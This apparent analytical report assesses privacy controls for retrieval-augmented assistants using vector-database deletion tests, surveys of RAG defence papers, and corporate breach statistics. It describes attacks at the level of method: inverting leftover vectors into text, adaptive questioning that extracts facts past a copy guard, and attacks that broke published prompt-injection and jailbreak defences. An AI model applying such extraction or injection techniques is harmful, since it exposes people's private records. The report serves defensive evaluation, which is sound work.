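Data may remain in a database after a search stops returning them. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests of three common kinds of vector database. These databases store a list of numbers, called a vector, for each passage. Many use a structure called HNSW, in which each vector links to similar ones and a search follows the links. Removing a vector would break some of these links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and hides it from results.

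The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a widely used open-source vector database, and deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors almost exactly by reading the index file directly. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function. They could not read the vectors in Weaviate, the third system, but its files grew after the deletion, which suggests, but does not prove, that the vectors remained.

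An attacker then has to turn the numbers back into text. Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text, calculates the guess's vector, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. They measured the result mainly with ROUGE-L, which scores the words that two texts share in the same order, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts:

| Deleted text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
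| Wikipedia articles | 0.207 |
| Biographies of living people | 0.185 |
| Invented clinical records | 0.085 |
| Real intensive-care notes | 0.005–0.009 |
| Real intensive-care notes, after retraining the attack | 0.232 |
| Text that an OpenAI model had turned into vectors | 0.020 |

A score of 0.2 is far from a full copy, but a few words can identify someone. The attack recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from 98 deleted biographies. To check that these details came from the deleted vectors, the researchers tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the database. The attack still recovered a correct detail from nine of them.

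The clinical results are weaker. The attack recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses from invented records made by a text generator, but Chakraborttii and colleagues treat those records as close to a best case for the attacker. On 100 real intensive care notes, the standard attack recovered almost nothing. It scored 0.232 only after the researchers retrained it on 43,324 pairs of vectors and medical texts, some from the same collection as the test notes, and changed how it searched for wording.

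In their survey of RAG defences, Liu and colleagues rightly conclude that the first clinical result, a near-zero score on an unprotected system, shows that the attack was weak and cannot show that a defence works. A firm also cannot infer from it that deleted doctors' letters are safe, because an attacker could train a better program on medical text.

The OpenAI result should be read with the same caution. Chakraborttii and colleagues say that an attacker need not know which model made the vectors, but their test compared finished reconstructions using three other models and did not try to invert vectors from those models. When they tried the attack on vectors from a different model, OpenAI's, it failed. The best-supported finding is that deleted vectors stay in the files, and how much text can be recovered depends heavily on the model and the kind of document.

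The attacker also needs the index files, not just access to the assistant. A dishonest administrator could have them, and others could get them from a badly configured cloud folder or a stolen backup. Anyone with these files may not need to reconstruct text from the vectors, since many RAG systems store the text of each passage beside its vector. The firm has to check that deleting an entry removes both.

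Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents clears the old vectors from the live files. The timings in *Ghost Vectors* imply that this takes about half a minute for 100,000 entries, so a firm could rebuild a small HR index every night. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a faster method, in which software encrypts the deleted vectors and destroys the key. It took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced text recovery to zero. It also produces a signed record of the deletion, which the firm could show a regulator.

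Chakraborttii and colleagues' comparison makes rebuilding look worse than it is. It lists text recovery as unchanged after a rebuild, because an attacker may have copied the files beforehand. But the encryption method has the same weakness, as they acknowledge later in the paper. Neither method affects vectors in last month's backup. The encryption method also fails if the key survives, and an ordinary deletion in SQLite, the database software they tested for storing keys, left the key recoverable.

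The firm therefore needs an expiry date for its backups. If it rebuilds the index nightly and overwrites backups after 30 days, it can tell Daniel the date by which the last copy of his letter's vectors should disappear. To test this, it can index the fake doctor's letter, save a copy of its vector and delete the letter in the normal way. After the next rebuild, an engineer opens the index file directly and looks for the saved vector. On day 31, the engineer looks for it in the oldest remaining backup.

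## What laboratory tests show about the controls

The example firm can plant a fake doctor's letter to check its own system, but it depends largely on published tests to choose between controls. Most of those tests did not measure whether protected information got out, so they provide no evidence about leaks.

### Four things a test can measure

| Measure | What the researchers count | What it misses |
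|---|---|---|
| Text copied | Runs of words from a protected document that appear in an answer | The same information in other words |
| Facts recovered | Protected facts that an attacker learns, in any wording | Copied passages that contain none of the chosen facts |
| Documents reconstructed | Source text that an attacker rebuilds from stored vectors or index files | Anything the assistant tells a user |
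| Access refused | Forbidden documents or questions that the system blocks | What happens to documents that it lets through |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose Daniel's letter opens with a 25-word notice about the clinic's opening hours, then gives three facts: he had a knee operation, it took place in early May, and he can't drive until June. With no control in place, a tester gets the assistant to repeat only the notice, word for word, so the test records one copied passage and no facts. The firm then adds a filter that blocks copied passages, and when the tester tries again, the assistant replies, "He had his knee operated on at the start of May and is off the road until June." The test now records no copied passages but all three facts, so the leak is much worse.

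Two measures of the same disclosures can move in opposite directions. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave simulated office agents equal numbers of items that a task required and confidential items that the recipient should not see. As both numbers rose from 1 to 12, GPT-5 became more likely to disclose at least one confidential item, but the share of confidential items it disclosed fell. A firm that tracked only the share would conclude that its assistant became safer as the number of items grew.

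### What 118 papers measured

Liu and colleagues, whose survey of 118 RAG defences is the source of the figures on missing permission labels, searched three databases for papers up to 17 July 2026. They found 8,978 separate records, selected 925 candidates by title and abstract, and obtained the full text of 824. Two members of a team of 32 trained annotators coded each paper separately, and a third settled disagreements. A paper qualified if it changed some part of a RAG system and reported a measured result for protection or for tracing answers to their sources. This produced 112 papers, and a check of 1,200 records excluded in the first screening added six.

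The annotators sorted the papers by their main measurement, regardless of what the papers claimed to protect. Each pair of annotators agreed on the category about 90% of the time.

| Main measurement | Papers |
|---|---|
| Protected wording in the answer | 8 |
| Personal details in the answer | 6 |
| Source text rebuilt by another route | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or statistical stand-in | 6 |
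| Access refused | 26 |
| Proof, after the event, that a system used a document collection | 18 |
| Resistance to false or hostile documents, or correct attribution | 47 |

Only 21 papers (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be rebuilt. It is hard to tell from a control's name what its designers tested. Papers on rewriting passages before the model reads them, for example, fall into six categories. When a vendor cites research showing that rewriting "protects" a RAG system, the firm has to find out what it protects against, such as copying or false documents.

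Only 16 papers treated an authorised user as the possible attacker. This is a serious gap for the example firm, because its staff have valid accounts and the assistant is supposed to answer them.

### Why a 92% success rate is weak evidence

Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported that its defence weakened it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that almost any defence works.

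Nearly all of these researchers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. Only one paper was rated good for independence. Researchers who test their own defence choose the attack and the settings, and can keep adjusting the defence until it passes. They are also less likely to publish a defence that failed, though the survey did not measure this.

The attackers in these tests were mostly weak. The attacker could ask one question in 51 papers and a fixed series of questions in 31, while 25 papers involved no questioning. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt each one to the previous reply, which any curious employee can do.

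The test data were also mostly not sensitive. The most common test collections were public question-and-answer sets, such as Natural Questions (35 papers), while 12 papers used the Enron emails, which are real office correspondence. A system that searches encyclopedia pages may leak little private information because it holds little. Another 72 papers raised serious concern because they did not show how much chance could have affected their results.

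Papers that used stricter measures reported success less often. Three of the six papers that looked for personal details in answers reported a clear improvement, compared with at least 94% of those that measured refused access, detection or resistance to hostile documents. Six papers is a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if the easier measures make the defences look more effective than they are.

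Defences against prompt injection can perform much worse in tests when the attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with the small model Qwen3-4B, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

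A separate search points to the same gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 135 papers in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They counted how many dealt with open-ended attacks, such as recovering as much as possible of an unknown collection or steering answers to questions nobody has asked yet. These included 31 of the 64 attack papers, but only two of the 56 defence papers and one of the 15 evaluation papers.

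The 92% covers only the papers that Liu and colleagues analysed. They could not obtain 101 candidate papers, and they estimate that their screening missed about 27 eligible ones. The missing papers probably use similar methods, so including them would not make the success rate more convincing.

### One system under several measures

Liu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, applying several measures to the same answers. They used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers, and wrote three questions about each to check whether an attacker had learned its facts. The attacker never saw these questions. For each request, the system fetched three documents and gave them to a model. The main model was the small Qwen3-8B.

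They tested four controls:

- A permission filter removed documents that the user could not open before the model read them.
- A similarity threshold dropped documents that matched the question too loosely.
- A summary prompt told the model to answer briefly in its own words.
- A copy guard removed any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that matched a protected document, after undoing simple changes of format.

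When an attacker had Qwen3-8B put separators between words, a simpler guard that compared the raw text missed 95.7% of the copying it should have stopped, while the guard that undid the formatting stopped all of it.

The adaptive attacker was a program that could ask three questions. After each reply it saw the released text, any refusal and any gaps left by the guard, and used them to choose the next question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the 40 test documents that the search had found:

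| Controls | Copied 20 tokens or more | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Copy guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Copy guard and summary prompt | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Copy guard and permission filter | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

The copy guard worked as designed, but the attacker still recovered nearly half of the facts. A date or a diagnosis takes only a few words, so it can get past a guard that checks for runs of eight words.

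The attacker's success depended mostly on how many questions it could ask. With the copy guard on, it recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A test that allowed only one question, as in 51 of the surveyed papers, would have made the guard look almost perfect.

In the last column, the number of source documents identified rose from 10 to 17 out of 40 with the guard. This rise could be chance, and with a smaller model the figure fell from 25% to 15%.

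Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training data rather than the documents. Models train on Wikipedia, and Qwen3-8B gave about a quarter of the right answers to a separate set of questions without any documents. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a longer test with seven questions, once with the relevant document in the context and once without it. With no control, including the document raised the share of facts recovered by 43.3 percentage points, so most of the leakage came from the documents. The summary prompt reduced copying by 36.2 points in that test but reduced the recovery of facts by only 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the recovery of facts that took at least four tokens to state by 16.3 points.

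The copy guard did better with human judges than in the automatic test. The judges read a separate sample of answers without knowing which controls had been on. For Qwen3-8B, they found substantial recovery of the source in a third of 18 unguarded answers and in none of 18 guarded ones. For the larger Phi-4-14B, the guard only reduced the share from 66.7% to 38.9%. The judges looked for substantial recovery of a document's content, whereas the automatic test counted single facts, and a single fact is enough to breach Daniel's privacy.

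### Permission filtering in the same experiment

Users could not open some of the documents, and could ask about others but not quote them. Without controls, four small models copied at least 20 tokens from 64% to 89% of these documents. The permission filter alone reduced that to between 30% and 47%. When the permission labels were correct, the filter kept every document that users could not open from reaching the model, so the remaining copying came from documents they could ask about. The copy guard then removed all of it.

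Adding the filter to the copy guard cut the adaptive attacker's recovery of facts from 48.3% to 22.5%. This is the largest improvement from any single addition in the table, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues did not run the filter alone against that attacker, so the experiment can't show how much the copy guard contributed to the combined result. The experiment does support the order of priorities in the section on access control, where fixed permission checks come before filters that inspect wording.

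In this test, blocking documents whose permission labels were missing lowered answer quality only slightly, from 0.25–0.37 across the four models to 0.23–0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. One label in eight was missing, so answer quality would fall further in a firm with more missing labels.

### What protection costs in answer quality

A control that refuses every question leaks nothing, so a test has to measure usefulness as well. One common measure is ROUGE-L, which the section on deletion used for rebuilt text. Researchers also use it to compare an assistant's answer with a reference answer, and then a high score is good. The usual version is

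ROUGE-L = 2 × L ÷ (m + n)

where L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. If the reference is "rest the knee for two weeks" and the assistant writes "rest your knee two weeks", four words match in order, so the score is 8 ÷ 11, or about 0.73. "Stay off your leg for a fortnight" is equally good advice but scores only 0.15, because it shares just the word "for". A fall in ROUGE-L may therefore mean worse answers or only different wording.

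Liu and colleagues cite a much larger fall in performance from protection, writing that filtering out distant documents lowered ROUGE-L from 0.39 to 0.13 in an earlier study. Although they checked each reported figure against the original papers, they attributed this one to the wrong control. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, report the fall to 0.13 for summarising the retrieved text, in tests on conversations between doctors and patients. With no documents, the system scored 0.10, so summarising removed nearly all the measurable benefit of retrieval.

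The distance filter, which drops any document whose vector is further from the question's than a set limit, did much better. In a random attack, Zeng and colleagues combined scraps of web text with a request to repeat the context. In a targeted attack, they asked about particular diseases.

| Maximum distance | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) | Passages copied in random attack | Records extracted in targeted attack |
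|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.39 | 121 | 122 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 5 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 73 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 0.6 almost ended the random attack with little loss of usefulness but barely affected the targeted one. A targeted question about a disease resembles one a patient would ask, so the filter can block it only by also rejecting useful documents. The example firm would have the same problem, because a snooping colleague's question about Daniel's absence looks like the sales manager's.

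These models are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later tests found a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four existing defences on the same data, which avoids much of the bias of researchers testing their own product. A strict similarity threshold nearly ended extraction but also made the search miss many relevant documents. A model that screened incoming questions blocked most attacks but failed against one called IKEA, which uses ordinary-looking questions and never asks for a copy.

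Instructions to protect privacy also make models leave out content that the recipient needs. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 disclosed at least one confidential item in 27.8% of tasks and passed on 93.0% of the necessary content. Asking it to withhold sensitive information reduced those figures to 21.3% and 81.0%. Asking it to consider who was sending what to whom reduced them to 22.1% and 84.9%, which is probably a better trade-off. For most firms, disclosure in one task out of five would still be far too many. Of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed confidential items least often, in 15.8% of tasks, but it passed on only about half of the necessary content.

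Such figures describe a trade-off only if the measure of usefulness is sound. Another common score, token F1, compares the words in an answer with a short reference answer and penalises extra words. With the same documents, Qwen3-8B scored 18.9 out of 100 when it answered freely and 46.8 when told to be brief. A control that shortens answers can therefore appear to improve them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the similarity threshold left Qwen3-8B's token F1 unchanged but lowered its score by 11.5 points on a measure less sensitive to length.

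### Small models and artificial attacks

Qwen3-8B is far less capable than the models that firms rent, the tests used Wikipedia pages rather than HR files, and the attacker was a script, which could not be deterred by the risk of being caught. Because of these differences, the 48.3% figure cannot be used to estimate how many of Daniel's medical details a colleague would obtain in a real firm.

This objection is weaker against the finding that the copy guard let facts through. The guard is ordinary software that compares wording, and a more capable model would paraphrase more fluently, leaving it less to match. Its failure in an easy test therefore counts against it in harder conditions too. A pass would have shown much less, because a stronger attacker might still have got through.

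The argument doesn't apply to every failure. A model that ignores an instruction to keep something private may do so because it is weak, and a newer one may obey. But in some tests, more capable models leaked more. Qi and colleagues found that when an attacker explicitly asked for the retrieved text, GPT-4o and its smaller version reproduced more of it than two small open models did. They attribute this to the GPT models' better instruction-following. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more useful content but also leaked more.

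In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,410 pairings of two agents talking to each other, each with its own user's personal details. Smaller models often leaked more than larger ones, though the results on size were mixed. Models that shared more of the information the task required also tended to disclose more that they should have withheld. All the models in these studies are well behind current ones, so it is unclear whether this link still holds.

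Some of these tests had no attacker and resembled everyday work, in which managers ask for thorough work and follow up on answers, so the complaint about artificial attacks doesn't apply to them. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5 leaked more when the user merely stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough job. When the user also listed useful sources without first checking them for confidential material, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. In Sharma and colleagues' dialogues, agents worked together on a task, and leakage rose by up to three times as conversations went from one turn to six.

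These studies are also artificial in some ways. Fu and colleagues used invented documents, and a model decided what counted as a disclosure. That model agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between two tested models or two prompts may not be real.

### Testing the whole assistant

Most of these tests examine one part of a system. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that runs an agent across all the kinds of data it uses under a single privacy policy, and they consider such a benchmark the tool the field most needs.

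The example firm can build a small version of such a test. Its nonsense-word test detects only copying, so the firm also needs to test for facts. It could write ten fake doctor's letters with three invented facts in each, such as an unusual operation, a date and a restriction on travel. No model can have learned these facts in training. Someone who did not build the assistant would then sign in as a sales manager and ask about each absence, with up to five follow-up questions that build on the replies. The tester would look for the 30 facts, in any wording, in the answers, tool calls, memory and logs.

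The firm would repeat the test, changing one control at a time. In each round, sales managers who did not know which controls were on would also judge whether 20 ordinary cover plans were still usable. If a new filter cut the leaked facts from six to five but made four of the plans unusable, the firm would have good reason to leave it out.

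## What breach and incident data show about the controls

In laboratory tests, researchers can switch one control on and off, but they usually use public documents and a scripted attacker. Breach studies cover real organisations with real records, but each organisation chose its own controls, so something other than the controls may explain why some leaked and others did not. Companies that earn money from security paid for most of the breach studies.

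### IBM's figures on AI access controls

The best-known figures come from an annual study of breached organisations. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts it, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that the findings favour.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Roughly one in five had a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data.

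In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, reported an AI-related breach. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls, so only two or three had them. In 2026, the share with an AI-related breach was 21%, or about 126 organisations. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the rise does not show that any particular organisation became less safe.

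IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.99 million for all breaches and $6 million for those in which attackers used AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) misreports $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's average, which was $4.44 million. Neither figure helps a firm judge whether its own assistant is safe, because attackers can use AI against a victim that has no LLM system, for example by imitating a director's voice on the phone.

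The 92% sounds like strong evidence for access controls, but it means little without the matching share among organisations that had no AI breach. If 92% of those also lacked the controls, organisations with an AI breach would be no different from the rest. The 40% figure allows a rough comparison:

| Access controls on AI | Had an AI breach | Had only other breaches | Total | Share with an AI breach |
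|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| No | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |
| All | 126 | 476 | 602 | 21% |

On these figures, organisations without the controls had an AI breach nearly eight times as often as those with them. The ratio comes from the two percentages alone, so it would be the same whatever the number of AI breaches:

(0.92 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.40) = 7.7

### Why the gap is not a measured effect

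The calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same controls, and they probably do not. ComplexDiscovery takes "proper" controls to mean role-based access and multifactor login on the models themselves, whereas the 40% counts organisations that apply any access controls at all to AI models and data. An organisation that protects its assistant with one shared password might count towards the 40% and still lack proper controls. If so, fewer than 40% of the organisations had proper controls, and the gap shrinks quickly as that share falls:

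| Share of all 602 with proper controls | AI breach rate with them | AI breach rate without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 32% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 24% | 2.9 |
| 8% | 21% | 21% | 1.0 |

The organisations also described their controls after the breach, when they had good reason to call them improper even if they had considered them proper before. If the controls made no difference, about 50 of the 126 organisations with an AI breach would have had proper ones, but only 10 reported having them. Hindsight is unlikely to have changed the roughly 40 answers needed to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

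Because every organisation in the study had a breach, the table shows how many of the breached organisations had an AI breach, not how likely an organisation is to have one. Two invented cases show how misleading this can be. Each compares 1,000 organisations that have the controls with 1,000 that do not:

| Case | Controls | AI breaches | Other breaches | AI share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
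| Controls halve every kind of breach | Yes | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| | No | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Controls do nothing, but firms with them notice more ordinary breaches | Yes | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| | No | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A study of breached organisations can find no difference when the controls work, and can make useless controls seem to cut AI breaches to a third.

An organisation that requires multifactor login for its AI systems has probably also checked its suppliers and cloud settings. This matters because compromised connected software and badly configured cloud services were the most common causes of AI breaches in the study, at 27% each, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). Organisations with no AI systems create a bias in the other direction. They have no AI access controls and cannot have an AI breach, so they make the group without controls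 look safer than it is.

IBM acknowledged in its 2025 report that its sampling was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It also believed the sample leaned towards organisations with mature privacy or security programmes, and it left out factors that might explain the results.

Some of the AI breaches IBM reports may not have been leaks, because IBM counts an event as a breach if it potentially put confidential records at risk. In IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), 60% of the AI-related incidents led to compromised data. In the full report for that year, 31% of the organisations with such an incident reported unauthorised access to sensitive data.

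Even if part of the gap is real, it is weak evidence about the document permissions that matter most to Daniel. Under ComplexDiscovery's definition, a firm has proper controls if it requires role-based access and multifactor login for its assistant, even if the assistant searches HR files through a service account that can read everything.

### Shadow AI

Access controls on an official assistant do not cover shadow AI, which is staff use of AI services that the organisation has not approved or cannot see. If the sales manager pastes Daniel's account list and the reason for his absence into a personal chatbot account, the firm's permission filter, logs and retention limits do not apply.

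Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on data from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. Verizon sells security services to businesses, so it benefits when they worry about leaks.

The 45% covers both authorised and unauthorised use, so it does not measure shadow AI. It includes employees who use their firm's approved assistant every day. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), nevertheless lists the rise under shadow AI.

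At the example firm, these rates would mean 300 regular users a year ago and 900 now. If the 67% applies to regular users, about 600 of them now use non-corporate accounts. Verizon says the percentage fell slightly over the year. If it was 70% a year ago, 210 people used such accounts then, and a firm that tracked only the percentage would miss that the number has nearly tripled.

An employee may use a personal account without leaking anything, for example to ask how to format a spreadsheet. Verizon has more direct evidence from its analysis of 858,440 events in which data loss prevention (DLP) software flagged data on its way to AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data, and 3.2% of policy violations involved research or technical documents. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in the DLP data, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. DLP software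 detects only transfers on the devices and networks it covers, so it would miss a photo of the screen that a manager uploads from their own phone.

Security incidents involving shadow AI affected 20% of the organisations in IBM's study in 2025 and 43% in 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and data loss or compromise followed in 49% of the 2026 cases. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for a problem they had ignored.

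### Approved tools and flagged uploads

Banning unapproved AI tools may not prevent most exposures of sensitive data. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog, in which 47% of security leaders said their organisation had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. Of those incidents, 77% involved a tool the company had approved. This means that about 36 in every 100 organisations had an exposure through an approved tool, and 11 had one only through other tools. BlackFog sells software for controlling what staff and agents send to AI services, so it gains if customers decide that approving a tool is not enough.

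Because 77% of the reported exposures involved approved tools, a ban on unapproved tools would not have prevented most of them. The figure does not show that approved tools are riskier per prompt, because that depends on how much staff use them. If staff send 90% of their prompts to approved tools, a prompt to an unapproved tool is about 2.7 times as likely to cause an exposure as a prompt to an approved one. If they send only half, a prompt to an approved tool is about 3.3 times as likely to cause one.

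BlackFog's results are also compatible with Verizon's, because an employee can log in to an approved chatbot with a personal account that the firm's contract does not cover. BlackFog would count the tool as approved, and Verizon would count the account as non-corporate.

Written AI policies are much more common than technical controls. In BlackFog's survey, 98% of organisations had a policy on AI use, but only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. In 35%, a written policy restricted what staff could put in prompts, but no software enforced it. These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In IBM's 2026 study, only 32% of organisations had an AI governance policy. A one-page rule about chatbots might count as a usage policy but not as a governance policy. The samples also differ, since every organisation in IBM's had suffered a breach.

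Security companies also publish counts of uploads that broke a rule. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports figures from Zscaler, which inspects its customers' internet traffic and sells the kind of inspection it recommends. In 2025, the volume of company data that employees sent to AI tools rose by 93%, and data loss prevention (DLP) violations involving ChatGPT rose by 99% to more than 410 million.

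A violation is an upload that matched a rule. The software may then block it, warn the user or only record it, so the 410 million violations are neither a count of leaks nor a count of prevented leaks. The total also rises when a firm improves detection. If better software flags 200 uploads a month instead of 100 and blocks them all, the firm records twice as many violations but leaks less data.

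Netskope, which sells similar products, reported that use of generative AI services tripled in a year, while prompts increased sixfold and sensitive-data leaks doubled, according to TechRadar's *Average organization now reporting over 200 GenAI-related data policy violations each month*. Leaks per prompt therefore fell by about two thirds. The average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month, and the figure reached 2,100 in the top quarter, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*.

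The lower rate per prompt could mean that warnings and approved tools are working, that most of the new prompts were harmless, or that the software recognises a smaller share of the sensitive ones. The example firm would have to check a random sample of unflagged prompts to find out which explanation is right, using the safeguards for reading staff prompts described in the previous section on logging.

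### Leaks that nobody counts

All these figures depend on somebody noticing a leak and reporting it. In IBM's 2025 study, 8% of organisations did not know whether their breach involved an AI security incident. If all of those breaches did, the share with an AI incident would be 21%, not 13%. In the same study, 11% could not answer a separate question about shadow AI.

Many organisations do not look for these leaks. In the same study, 37% had AI governance policies, and 34% of those, about 13% of all the organisations, regularly checked for unapproved AI.

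Outsiders often bring ordinary breaches to light. In 2025, outsiders with no bad intent identified 31% of the breaches IBM studied, and attackers disclosed another 19%. Neither group would uncover a sales colleague reading about Daniel's operation in the shared calendar. The colleague may not realise that the entry is a leak, and Daniel may never learn that anyone saw it.

Such a leak would also be too small for IBM's study. The breaches in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management. If the example firm's assistant exposed one HR record for each of its 2,000 staff, the breach would fall below that range.

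Verizon defines a breach more strictly than IBM, counting only incidents where somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. Its breach count would therefore exclude EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the Copilot flaws with no known theft, although several safeguards failed. Verizon also notes that a "culture of secrecy" around incidents often hides the details.

Under-reporting makes totals too low and can also reverse comparisons. Suppose that 100 firms keep good logs, 40 of them have a leak and 36 notice it. Another 100 firms keep no logs, 60 of them have a leak and 15 notice it. In a survey, 36% of the firms with logs and 15% of those without would report a leak, so logging would seem to cause leaks. In BlackFog's survey, only 48% of security leaders could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so the rest can hardly be sure how much they have leaked.

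### Studies with a comparison group

Insurers and brokers have data on firms that did not have an incident as well as those that did, which avoids the main fault in IBM's design. Marsh McLennan, which arranges cyber insurance and advises on risk, combined its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims data also included notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each control, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* calculates

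signal strength = P(claim | no control) ÷ P(claim | control)

where P is the share of firms with a claim or notice in each group. A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have one. These are some of the results:

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps secure settings in force on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
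| Security monitoring with alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests | 1.76 | 89% |

The results for administrator rights and monitoring are mildly encouraging, and they are the most relevant here because those controls resemble least privilege and logging. But Marsh McLennan assessed each control separately, and firms that have one usually have several, so each ratio includes some of the other controls' effect.

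Another problem with the top result is that it compares the 96% of firms that enforced secure settings with the 4% that did not. Firms that omit such a common measure probably neglect other things too.

The same result shows how misleading a bare percentage of victims can be. Even if secure settings really do reduce claims by a factor of 5.58, about 81% of claims would still come from firms that had them:

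0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.04 × 5.58) = 0.81

An accurate headline that four out of five victims had secure settings would make an effective control look useless. IBM's 92% figure could make AI access controls look more effective than they are if few organisations have proper ones.

Requiring multifactor login for remote access had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts had one of 0.85, meaning that firms that did so were about 18% more likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect, and firms that used multifactor login for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data together scored 1.44. An extra login check is unlikely to attract attackers, so firms that used it for administrator accounts probably differed in some other way, such as being larger or having been attacked before. The same differences could distort the other ratios.

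The questionnaire also relies on firms to report their security accurately. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models how often insurers should audit policyholders, who can overstate their security to get a cheaper policy. If a firm falsely reports a control and then files a claim, the control looks less effective than it is.

A separate Marsh McLennan analysis used data from Bitsight, which rates firms' security from the outside, instead of self-reports. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* says Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had incidents with others that did not, and found statistically significant correlations between incidents and Bitsight's measures. Bitsight sells those measures. An outside rating also cannot show whether an internal assistant checks permissions before it searches HR files.

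Laws that take effect in some places before others allow another kind of comparison. But a law that requires firms to report breaches will increase the number of reported breaches even if the real number falls. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti avoided this problem in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) by counting identity thefts instead of breaches. They estimated that US state disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The GDPR is harder to evaluate this way because it began to apply throughout the EU on the same day in 2018, leaving no member state for comparison.

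Firms can also run randomised trials on their own staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Employees who were trained when they fell for a simulated phishing email did hardly any better afterwards than those who received no training. The example firm could test DLP warnings in the same way. The software would warn a randomly chosen half of the staff when a prompt seems to contain health information, and would only record the event for the other half. The firm would then compare how many of these prompts each half sent.

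A simple before-and-after comparison at one firm is much weaker evidence that a control works, because firms tend to add controls after a bad year. Suppose a firm averages two leaks a year, has five in 2025 by bad luck and installs a filter in January 2026. If it has two leaks in 2026, the filter will seem to have prevented 60% of leaks even if it did nothing.

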